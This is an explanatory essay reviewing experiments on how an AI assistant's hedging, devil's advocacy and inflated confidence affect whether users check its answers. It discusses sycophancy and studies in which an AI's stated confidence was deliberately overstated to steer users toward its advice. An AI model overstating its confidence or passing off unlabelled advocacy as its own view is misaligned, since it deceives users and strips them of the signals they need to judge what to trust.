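# Should AI systems argue strong positions to provoke user scrutiny?

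## In what ways can an AI state a position, and how is its effect on reasoning measured?

Many of the questions people ask AI assistants have no certain answer, so the wording of a reply conveys both which way the evidence points and how strongly. Some designers think the wording should be exactly as firm as the evidence warrants, so that users know when to check. Others think users hardly check an assistant's replies when they are smooth and measured, and that one that argued a strong position would make them think harder. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have started testing both ideas on people.

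Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a product will be ready by 1 March. The core features work, but testing has slipped twice and the schedule has no room for a third slip. On this evidence, the assistant estimates a 65% chance that the product will be ready. It could reply in any of five styles.

| Style | Reply | What the user learns | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated hedge | "About 65% likely. The core features work, but one more slip in testing would miss the date." | The estimate and the main reason for doubt | Little, if the assistant's 65% claims come true about 65% of the time |
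| Plain sincere opinion | "I think it will be ready. The core features work." | Which side the assistant favours | By how much: 55% and 95% could produce the same sentence |
| Labelled devil's advocacy | "Let me argue the other side, whatever my own view. It won't be ready: testing has slipped twice and the schedule has no slack." | The case against readiness, and that a role produced it | The assistant's estimate |
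| Unlabelled devil's advocacy | "It won't be ready. Testing has slipped twice and the schedule has no slack." | The case against readiness | The estimate, and the fact that it points the other way |
| Overstatement | "It will be ready, I'm 90% sure. The core features work." | Which side the assistant favours | The 25 points of confidence that the evidence doesn't support |

Labeled and unlabeled devil's advocacy contain the same argument, but the label lets the user weigh it on its merits and then ask for the assistant's estimate. If the label is missing, the user would naturally read "It won't be ready" as the assistant's own conclusion, which raises a question of honesty as well as usefulness. Overstatement misleads differently, by keeping the direction of the estimate but exaggerating its degree. ("Estimate" and "view" here mean the number the assistant would give if asked directly, whether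 or not an AI has beliefs in the human sense.) Hedges aren't always calibrated either. For example, "It may or may not be ready" sounds modest but gives the user no estimate.

All five styles are distinct from sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI models to excessively agree with, flatter or validate users. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) quotes a popular older definition, under which a sycophantic model favors answers that match the user's beliefs over answers that are true. If the user mentions having already promised customers the 1 March date, a sycophantic assistant might go from 65% to "I'm 90% sure". But overstatement can just as easily run against the user's hopes, in which case it isn't sycophantic.

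### Why provoke, and why not

In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024), Sarkar, Xu and colleagues argue that people tend to settle for a result that is good enough, and so will probably accept AI output that contains no obvious error. They think more accurate models would not solve this problem, because much office work has no single right answer to check against. They built a spreadsheet tool that suggests criteria for a shortlist and then adds "provocations", short texts that criticise those criteria and point out risks or alternatives.

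A balanced answer can leave the reader little to question. Sarkar (2024), in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, describes a user who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot reported a general consensus that Jefferson was complex and contradictory, a champion of democracy who owned hundreds of slaves. That answer contains no error to catch and hardly a claim to dispute. An estimate of "about 65%" may be accepted just as easily, whereas "It won't be ready" invites a reply, especially from a user who knows why testing slipped and whether it will slip again. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, go further and consider confrontational or rude systems, which might force users to face their assumptions. Their material comes from exploratory work and a workshop on fictional technologies, so it offers design ideas but no measured effects.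 They say responsible use depends on consent, context and framing, and Sarkar concedes that constant criticism would frustrate users.

The case against provocation begins with the concern that people who accept fluent answers without checking them may do the same with a fluent provocation. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some problems and confidently give the tempting wrong one on others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those with access scored 71.0% when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although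 about half the chatbot's answers were faulty.

These results seem to count against the hope that a bold claim will provoke users to argue, but they aren't decisive. Shaw and Nave did not vary how firmly the chatbot spoke, so their results cannot separate the effect of its confidence from the effect of its giving an answer at all. The wrong answers were also the ones people find intuitive, so users had little reason to be surprised. Shaw and Nave suggest that output that violates expectations can prompt more careful thought. They did not test whether a claim such as "It won't be ready" would do that for a user who expects the opposite.

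The effect probably also depends on how well the user knows the subject. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked back at two small trials, one of an art companion that asks questions (13 people) and one of a tool for planning AI privacy (12 people). Many participants paused to consider their own view. Those who knew the subject were more willing to challenge the system and sometimes found it condescending. Novices sometimes treated it as an expert and may have given its suggestions too much weight. The trials are too small to give more than a hint, but the hint is worrying because novices are the users who most need to check the system's suggestions.

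### The answer-advice-answer experiment

Most studies of AI advice use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants worked through 50 prediction tasks with AI advice, and the researchers compared their first and final answers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) and found this sequence in 20 of them.

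Without the user's first answer, a final answer of "ready" that matches the AI's could mean that the user deferred to the AI or that they thought so all along. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one. Reliance can't be measured where the two agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible outcomes when they disagree on a question with a right and a wrong answer.

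| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Stays right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Becomes wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Becomes right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Stays wrong | Underreliance (also "incorrect self-reliance") |

Some studies use these terms more loosely. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies follow an older convention that counts any wrong final answer matching wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person was wrong from the start. Two experiments can therefore report very different rates of overreliance for the same behaviour.

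Requiring people to answer before they get the AI's help also changes the behaviour being measured. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), a study of 130 people, those who had to attempt an answer first did better than those who had the AI's help from the beginning and those who had no AI. They also sent the AI more prompts. Experiments with this requirement may therefore understate how far people defer in daily life, where they usually ask the assistant before committing to an answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that a conversation with a chatbot rarely has one moment of decision. A user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation, or adopt its framing several turns before any answer appears. Of the 22 reviewed studies, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI, so such experiments are better for comparing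 styles than for estimating how often professionals accept bad advice at work.

### What counts as better judgement

Accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, is the obvious outcome to measure, but it depends heavily on how good the AI is. Someone who copies an AI that is right nine times in ten will score 90% without thinking. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary for managers of Shaw and Nave's work, acknowledges that deferring can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate. Researchers therefore report overreliance and underreliance alongside accuracy.

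Researchers also measure belief change. For yes-or-no answers, they can count how often people switch to the AI's side. For numerical answers, they can use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the initial gap. For example, a user who starts at 50%, hears 90% and ends at 70% has given the advice a weight of one half. People's opinions of the AI are a poor substitute for these measures. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. Similarly, a user may report that a provocation "really made me think" without having changed their decision.

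The most direct effect expected of provocation is that users put in more effort. Experimenters can time people or, as Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, track whether they open sources and ask follow-up questions. But people who check more don't necessarily judge better. If an AI correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions like the one about 1 March, a user who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. Suppose a more provocative style makes the user suspicious, and they reject one answer in five with no better idea of which ones are wrong. On average they reject 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, and their score drops to 68. An experimenter who measured only overreliance would still report a success, because the user accepted 16 wrong answers instead of 20.

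*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an evaluation, with real participants, of three interventions against overreliance on language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some configurations, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, which means accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI inappropriately.

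A study that measures users' confidence also needs to measure their accuracy. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so the results don't show how often assistants mislead people. Participants could always decline to answer, and one experiment also recorded confidence. Among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The share of "I don't know" responses fell from 17% to 1%. Measuring confidence alone would have made the AI seem very helpful, even though it made answers much less accurate. Forcing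 everyone to answer would also have hidden the fall in "I don't know" responses.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right, lets researchers catch this kind of failure. For probabilities they often use the Brier score, which takes the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and averages it over many claims. Lower is better. Suppose the true chance that the product is ready by 1 March really is 65%. The average cost of each forecast is then:

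- Saying 65%: 0.65 × (1 − 0.65)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.65)² = 0.2275
- Saying 90%: 0.65 × (1 − 0.90)² + 0.35 × (0 − 0.90)² = 0.29

The 90% forecast receives a smaller penalty than the 65% forecast if the product is on time, 0.01 against 0.1225, but a much larger one if it is late, 0.81 against 0.4225. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from uncertainty that nobody can remove, and the second from misstating the chance, which here adds 0.25², or 0.0625. Saying 90% is even worse on average than saying 50%, which has a penalty of 0.25. Experiments need many questions to show this, because the overstated forecast will score better on a single launch 65% of the time.

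The same score applies to the user's own forecast, but the comparison is less clear-cut because people often move only part of the way towards advice. Take a user who starts at 50% and gives any advice a weight of one half. After hearing 65% they end at 57.5%, for a penalty of about 0.233. After hearing 90% they end at 70%, for a penalty of 0.230, so the overstatement makes their forecast very slightly better. A user who takes the 90% at face value gets a penalty of 0.29. The weight is also unlikely to stay fixed. *Annie, Are You Okay?* notes that people often discount advice more the further it lies from their first judgement. Experiments are needed to find out how much weight people give to a confident AI and whether its confidence changes that weight.

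## Does calibrated hedging lead people to check an answer?

Few people have time to check every answer, so calibrated hedging is meant to show them which ones to check first. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. It hedges 30 of its answers, and half of those are wrong, while only 5 of the 70 unhedged answers are wrong. A user who checks only the hedged answers will find 15 of the 20 errors. If the assistant hedged 30 answers at random, the user would check just as many but find only 6 errors on average.

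Calibrated hedging helps users catch errors only if the assistant's wording matches its reliability, users take the wording roughly as meant, and they respond by checking well enough to find the error. The evidence is strongest that people respond to hedges. It is weaker on whether models hedge in the right places and whether checking leads to better answers.

### Do models hedge in the right places?

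In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then used the ratings to train a small program that gives a hedged sentence a confidence score. They put factual questions to a range of models and measured calibration and discriminability. They scored discriminability as the chance that a randomly picked right answer sounds more confident than a randomly picked wrong one, so 50% is no better than a coin toss.

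When the models simply answered the questions, most scored close to 50%. Telling them to hedge when unsure raised scores by varying amounts. On one set of hard factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 62% to 82%, but GPT-5 only from 50% to 53%. Tao and colleagues infer that models have some usable signal of their own uncertainty but need prompting to express it. They also trained a small model to hedge without the instruction, and its score on a separate set of questions rose from 50% to 73%. Newer models have since replaced most of the ones they tested, but the gap between prompted and unprompted hedging still matters because ordinary users rarely tell an assistant to hedge.

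Perhaps a model's hedges are consistent in a way that human readers miss. If a model always wrote "perhaps" when it was about 80% confident, users could learn what its "perhaps" meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of private code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. Then they averaged these figures for each hedge. (Confidence in this sense can be misplaced, since a model may repeat the same wrong answer every time.)

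Each hedge's average confidence was fairly steady within one set of questions but drifted across sets. For GPT-5, the typical gap between a hedge's average and the model's confidence in a new sentence grew from 11 points to 26 when the new sentence came from another set. The hedges also clustered in a narrow range of confidence. Most models ranked them in a similar order from one set to the next, but largely because Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the items. When they left it out, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A user can therefore learn something from whether a model hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

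Part of the difficulty may be that models don't know how reliable they are. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) avoided that problem by showing each of nine models 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, then another for how uncertain the estimates were. These quantities are different, since a 65% chance that a launch will be ready by 1 March could be based on records of hundreds of similar launches or on a hunch. The researchers scored the models from 0 to 1 on whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers, with a deduction for phrases a model never used.

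GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and its phrases also came close to the ranges that experts attach to them. On uncertainty it scored 0.37, and none of the nine models scored above 0.40. All of them used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the numbers. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also acknowledge that avoiding extreme language about cancer or floods may be sensible. Still, at least one recent model can put a known probability into words very well. This suggests that the harder parts of saying "about 65%" are now arriving at a trustworthy figure and conveying how certain it is.

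### Do people read the hedges as meant?

Wording has a large effect on whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Between those extremes, "I'm pretty sure it's" got 52% and "I'm pretty confident it's" got 84%, although most writers would treat the two as interchangeable. Tao and colleagues point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% confidence to one reader and 70% to another.

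Readings also differ between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, first had three models answer exam questions in five languages, with a phrase expressing confidence in each answer. When GPT-4o used a phrase that conveyed near-certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the average across languages was 49%. (Models rarely add such phrases unasked, so the researchers prompted for them, using equal numbers of confident and unsure examples.)

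The researchers then recruited bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language pair. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

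GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, in line with how people use the two languages, but the same people were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues estimated the chance of someone relying on a wrong answer from GPT-4o by multiplying the error rate of its strongly worded answers by the rate at which people relied on them. The result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography trivia, but they suggest that people pay less attention to hedges where hedging is the norm.

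People relied most on plain replies such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones. So if an assistant is unsure but answers plainly, without a hedge, people will trust it about as much as wording can make them.

### Do people check more, and catch more errors?

An early experiment had encouraging results. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these groups saw no hedges. In another, half the answers opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...".

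First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. The gain in accuracy can't come from indiscriminate suspicion, which would have led people to reject as many right answers as wrong ones in this study. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that people accepted nearly all the right answers with or without hedges, but accepted about two thirds of the wrong ones without hedges and about half with them. People in the first-person group also reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

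Kim and colleagues assigned the hedges without regard to whether an answer was right, so the hedges can't have shown people where the errors were. Within the first-person group, participants were about as accurate when the answer was hedged (75.7%) as when it wasn't (73.6%). More likely, reading "I'm not sure" every so often made people warier of the whole system. That wariness helps when the system is wrong half the time, but might do more harm than good when it is nearly always right. People with no AI at all scored 74.2%, so in this experiment the hedges roughly offset the harm from using an unreliable system.

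First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid them. Microsoft still recommends these hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

A newer experiment shows how this can happen. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people the same kind of medical questions, again with four right and four wrong AI answers. The interface included links and a search panel, and recorded whether people used them. One group saw no uncertainty information. A second saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the AI's claim, with a score for each ("relation-level" uncertainty). A fourth saw the answer's words shaded red, with deeper shades for words the model had given a lower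 probability ("token-level" uncertainty).

| What people saw | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram with a score per argument | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shading on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, the opposite of what a warning should do, possibly because most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so a wrong answer can show very little red. The single score and the diagram both made people less sure of their own answers, but the score didn't change how often they agreed with the AI or how much they checked. None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

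The diagram had the largest effect on checking, which it reduced. People who saw it clicked links on 31.8% of questions, against 55.7% for those with no uncertainty information, and ran searches on 24.7%, against 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. That is a real risk, but their figures also suggest that most of the lost searches were on right answers, where there was no error to find. People with the diagram searched on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and only 15.7% of those it got right, whereas people with no uncertainty information showed no significant difference. The two groups accepted wrong answers about equally often (51.9% with the diagram, 51.7% without), so people with the diagram reached judgements of similar quality with less searching. However, they also clicked fewer links on wrong answers,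 so the drop in checking was far from limited to right answers.

The experiment can't settle which level of detail is best, because the displays differed in how they estimated uncertainty as well as in how they looked. The researchers also left the scores uncalibrated, to match what current systems would show. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that checking leads to correct answers. One participant reported checking carefully by web search and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right. On a hard medical question, a user can take the warning seriously, open the sources and still not be able to tell which side is right.

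Neither experiment used hedges that reliably matched the AI's accuracy, so neither tested calibrated hedging as its supporters intend it. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study that came closer by varying how well a music recommender's stated confidence was calibrated. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though people could still reject good suggestions. But a poor song choice does little harm, and people can't look up a right answer on musical taste.

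### What conversation logs show

In experiments, participants know that their answers count and often have a search box in front of them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied what users do on their own. It used 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model sorted these replies into accepting (carrying on without visible doubt), checking ("What is your source?") and challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction). Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

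Hedging made little difference to whether users checked or challenged an answer. Relative to accepting, users were 1.10 times as likely to check a hedged answer as an unhedged one, and 1.04 times as likely to challenge it. If 10 users checked an unhedged answer for every 100 who accepted it, 11 would check a hedged answer for every 100 who accepted it. Hedging favoured checking over challenging by a ratio of only 1.06, although it was the only feature of the answers whose effects on the two the researchers could distinguish. The ratio was 1.26 in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where users challenged hedged answers less than unhedged ones.

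Confident wording was also associated with slightly more challenges from users, by a factor of 1.08, but had no clear link to checking. This fits the idea that a firm claim gives people something to challenge, but the effect is tiny. The topic, purpose and stage of a conversation predicted users' replies better than the features of the answer did, though neither predicted them well. Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged answers in more than 70% of those exchanges.

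These figures are correlations, and there are good reasons to doubt that the hedges caused the checking. A hard or disputed question makes a model more likely to hedge and may also make the user more likely to ask for a source, even if the hedge has no effect. Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, answer length, model and stage of the conversation, but not for the question's difficulty or stakes. Hedges also tend to appear with other cues, such as disclaimers, and the researchers analysed one cue at a time.

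The logs could also understate how often hedging leads people to check an answer, because they don't record clicks on sources or searches in another browser tab. A user who reads "I'm not sure", looks the matter up elsewhere and carries on with the conversation is counted as accepting the answer. A user who leaves to consult a doctor drops out of the data. The web searches reported to Kim and colleagues are weak evidence that hedging mainly sends people to outside sources. If it does, the logs miss most of its effect.

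The logs also don't record whether an answer was right, so readers can't tell from them whether scrutiny caught an error or whether the hedges were calibrated. The labels are imperfect too. One person reviewed 200 replies labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many such replies the model had failed to label.

### What if an assistant hedges everything?

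A common objection is that assistants hedge so often that the hedges carry no information. If every answer begins with "I could be wrong, but", users have no reason to check one answer rather than another, and they soon stop reading the phrase. Some evidence supports this objection. Biswas and Lin found uncertainty language in 62% of the Grok answers in their data. The models in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* described nearly every forecast as somewhat certain or somewhat uncertain, and bilingual readers discounted hedges in the language where hedges were most common.

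Defenders of hedging can reply that this objection applies only to uncalibrated hedging. A hedge is informative if it appears on doubtful answers and not on solid ones, so the remedy for indiscriminate hedging is to place hedges better. The objection doesn't justify dropping them, because stating everything firmly is just as uninformative as hedging everything. Going by the figures in *Relying on the Unreliable*, it would also lead people to accept far more of the errors.

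I think the reply is mostly right, but calibration alone isn't enough.

An assistant that is right on 80 of 100 questions could attach "about 80% likely" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but the user still wouldn't know which 20 to worry about. The user also needs discriminability, which the earlier assistant provided by hedging only 30 answers. If that assistant says 50% for the hedged answers and 93% for the rest, it is equally well calibrated but far more useful. Its average penalty under the Brier score is about 0.12, against 0.16 for saying 80% every time.

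When cases are hard to tell apart, a cautious forecaster may honestly put ten different product launches at between 60% and 70%, and the numbers will then do little to help a user choose which to look into. A reason can help where the number doesn't. "One more slip in testing would miss the date" gives the user a reason to ask the testers, and the argument diagram, which also gave reasons for doubt, was the display associated with better-aimed searches. Hedging still leaves the user to decide whether to check, unlike an interface that requires people to reason first.

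## Can overstated confidence improve people's judgement?

Overstatement might help people who underweight good advice. In the earlier launch example, a user who moved only halfway towards the assistant's figure ended up with a slightly better forecast after hearing 90% than after hearing the honest 65%. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) reports what seems to be the earliest direct test of this idea.

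### An AI tuned to sound surer

Participants answered 32 either-or questions on one of four subjects, such as the period of a painting or the city in a photograph. They answered on a slider running from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. Then they saw advice presented as an AI's on the same slider and could change their answer. They earned more for confident right answers and less for confident wrong ones, but got no feedback during the task. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which made it roughly calibrated, with an average gap of about 7 points between confidence and accuracy.

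The researchers first recorded how 246 people used the unaltered advice. People changed their answer only about half the time, so the researchers modelled users in two stages. One small neural network predicted whether a person would move at all, and a second predicted how far they would move if they did. The researchers then looked for a way of restating the AI's confidence that would make these simulated users' final answers as good as possible. If the AI's real confidence in its answer is *c*, the user sees:

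shown confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α*L* + β))), where *L* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the AI's real confidence, and β raises every figure. With α = 1 and β = 0, the user sees the real figure. With both at 1, the formula multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Confidence of 60% is odds of 1.5 to 1, which become about 4.1 to 1, so the user sees 80%. Confidence near 50% appears as about 73%, and 95% appears as 98%. The AI recommends the same answer as before, and the display still shows higher confidence for answers the AI is surer of. The version the researchers settled on had a large β, so it displayed fairly high confidence even for the AI's least certain recommendations.

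They then recruited about 50 new people in the United States for each task and randomly showed them either the original or the inflated confidence. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports accuracy gains of roughly 2 to 6 percentage points. The researchers repeated two of the tasks with 50 people each in the United Kingdom, where inflated confidence raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. With only about 25 people in each group, the figure for any single task is imprecise, but the improvement across both countries was statistically significant.

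Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments "can mislead the user" and say the method isn't currently suitable for practical use. They wanted to show that designers should consider how people respond to an AI's confidence.

### Why it worked

People underused advice that was much better than their own judgement. On paintings, unaided people were right 64% of the time and the AI 90%. In a follow-up experiment on paintings, people's final answers were right 79% of the time when they saw the AI's original confidence and 83% when they saw the inflated confidence. Overstatement recovered only part of the accuracy people lost by not deferring to the AI.

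The researchers imagine a user who follows advice only if it is at least 10 points more confident than they are. If this user is 70% sure of an answer, they will ignore an AI that is 75% sure of the opposite, even though the AI is more reliable. If the AI showed 81% instead, they would switch. By the same logic, an AI should understate its confidence to a user who gives way too easily. Many users of current chatbots may well do so, since Shaw and Nave's participants followed the chatbot about four times in five when it was wrong.

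The follow-up also included a group who saw the same high confidence on every question, so they couldn't use it to tell which answers were doubtful. After adjustment for people's first answers, this group's accuracy rose by 29.1 points, compared with 28.5 with the formula and 19.0 with the original confidence. The groups were too small to show which of the two inflated displays worked better, but the result suggests that much of the gain came from pushing people towards the AI's answer on every question.

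The study supports overstated confidence as a way to get people to accept good advice, but it doesn't show whether overstatement makes them scrutinize that advice more. Participants had no sources to consult and nobody to argue with, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone took a second look at a painting. They also didn't compare inflated confidence with an honest alternative, such as telling people that the AI gets 90% of the paintings right and the average person 64%.

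### When the AI is barely better than the user

No later experiment appears to have repeated the test with the same formula, but a similar one had the opposite result. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also used city photographs. Its AI was right 70% of the time, and unaided people scored about 65%. The study divided 126 people into three groups, which received the same advice with stated confidence averaging 60%, 70% or 80%. People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points when the stated confidence matched the AI's accuracy, by 7.2 points when it was overstated, and by 6.5 points when it was understated.

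Overstated confidence led people to switch to wrong advice more often, 41% of the time compared with 28% without it. It didn't help them accept correct advice, which both groups rejected 73% of the time.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Effect of overstatement on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, Vodrahalli and colleagues (UK) | 64% | 90% | +8.5 points |
| City photographs, Vodrahalli and colleagues (UK) | 71% | 87% | +1.7 points |
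| City photographs, Li and colleagues | 65% | 70% | −4.7 points |

(The figures for people alone in the first two rows come from the American participants.) The experiments differed in other ways, so three rows can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. If the AI is far better than the user, almost any push towards it helps. If the two are nearly equal, users do best by accepting the right advice and rejecting the wrong advice. With honest confidence, Li and colleagues' participants improved from about 65% to about 77%, which is better than they could have done by always deferring to the AI. The simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues show a similar pattern. The predicted benefit of inflating the AI's confidence fell from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate.

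Warning people about an AI's overconfidence may limit only some of the harm. Without a warning, just 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants about it in advance and gave them feedback during ten practice questions. This time 74% recognised it, and they accepted wrong advice less often. But they also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy rose by only 8.0 points, compared with 12.5 for people who had the same support and an AI that stated its confidence accurately. People seem to have concluded that the AI's answers were unreliable because its confidence was, although its answers were just as good as before.

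Misplaced confidence does even more damage. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people logic puzzles and an AI that was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles where the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but by only 2 points where it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. That is much worse miscalibration than inflating every confidence figure, because the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, so the result doesn't refute Vodrahalli and colleagues. It does show how heavily people rely on confidence when they decide what to accept.

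Designers can also adjust stated confidence up or down to suit how users interpret it. People tend to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. If users treat a stated 90% as 80%, a system could say 90% when it means 80%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this correction on forecasts of rain and loan repayment, with 325 people across all versions. People's decisions followed the corrected forecasts more closely than ordinary calibrated ones, although they didn't report trusting the system more. But this is again a measure of uptake, not of whether the decisions were better.

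*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 703 people played a card game with an AI's help. The researchers used a method called multicalibration to adjust the AI's confidence figures, aiming to make them accurate both when people were sure of their own predictions and when they weren't. This improved people's decisions. It seems more promising than overstating confidence, because it makes the figures more useful without making them false.

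### What happens with repeated use

Vodrahalli and colleagues treated users as unchanging and didn't study how they adapt to an AI over time. Someone who uses an assistant every day also has to decide which of its many answers to check, and overstatement makes that harder.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. Fifty are each 60% likely to be right, and the other fifty are each 95% likely. On average, the first fifty contain 20 errors and the second fifty contain 2.5, for a total of 22.5. The user has time to check 50 answers and, for simplicity, finds every error in the answers they check.

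- If the assistant states its confidence honestly, the user checks the fifty doubtful answers and catches 20 errors on average.
- If the assistant states 95% for everything, the user can only pick 50 answers at random, and catches 11.25.

The user does the same amount of work in both cases, but overstatement leaves 11.25 errors undetected instead of 2.5. Even more errors could go undetected in practice, because someone who believes the 95% figure will expect only five errors and may not bother to check 50 answers.

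This example assumes that overstatement hides every difference between the answers. An assistant that argued every position equally strongly would come close to that. With α and β both at 1, the formula would still show the two kinds of answer differently, as 80% and 98%, so a user who checked the lower fifty would still catch 20 errors. But people may instead check whatever falls below some fixed level. A user who checks everything under 75% would check all the doubtful answers from an honest assistant but none from one that used the formula.

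Perhaps users would learn to discount an assistant that exaggerates. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers asked 200 people to judge, over 50 rounds, whether an AI was right. Participants had little information besides the AI's stated confidence, but they learned the truth after every round. Those with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten, about the same as people whose AI had been honest (86%). The share of its wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% at first to 19% by the end.

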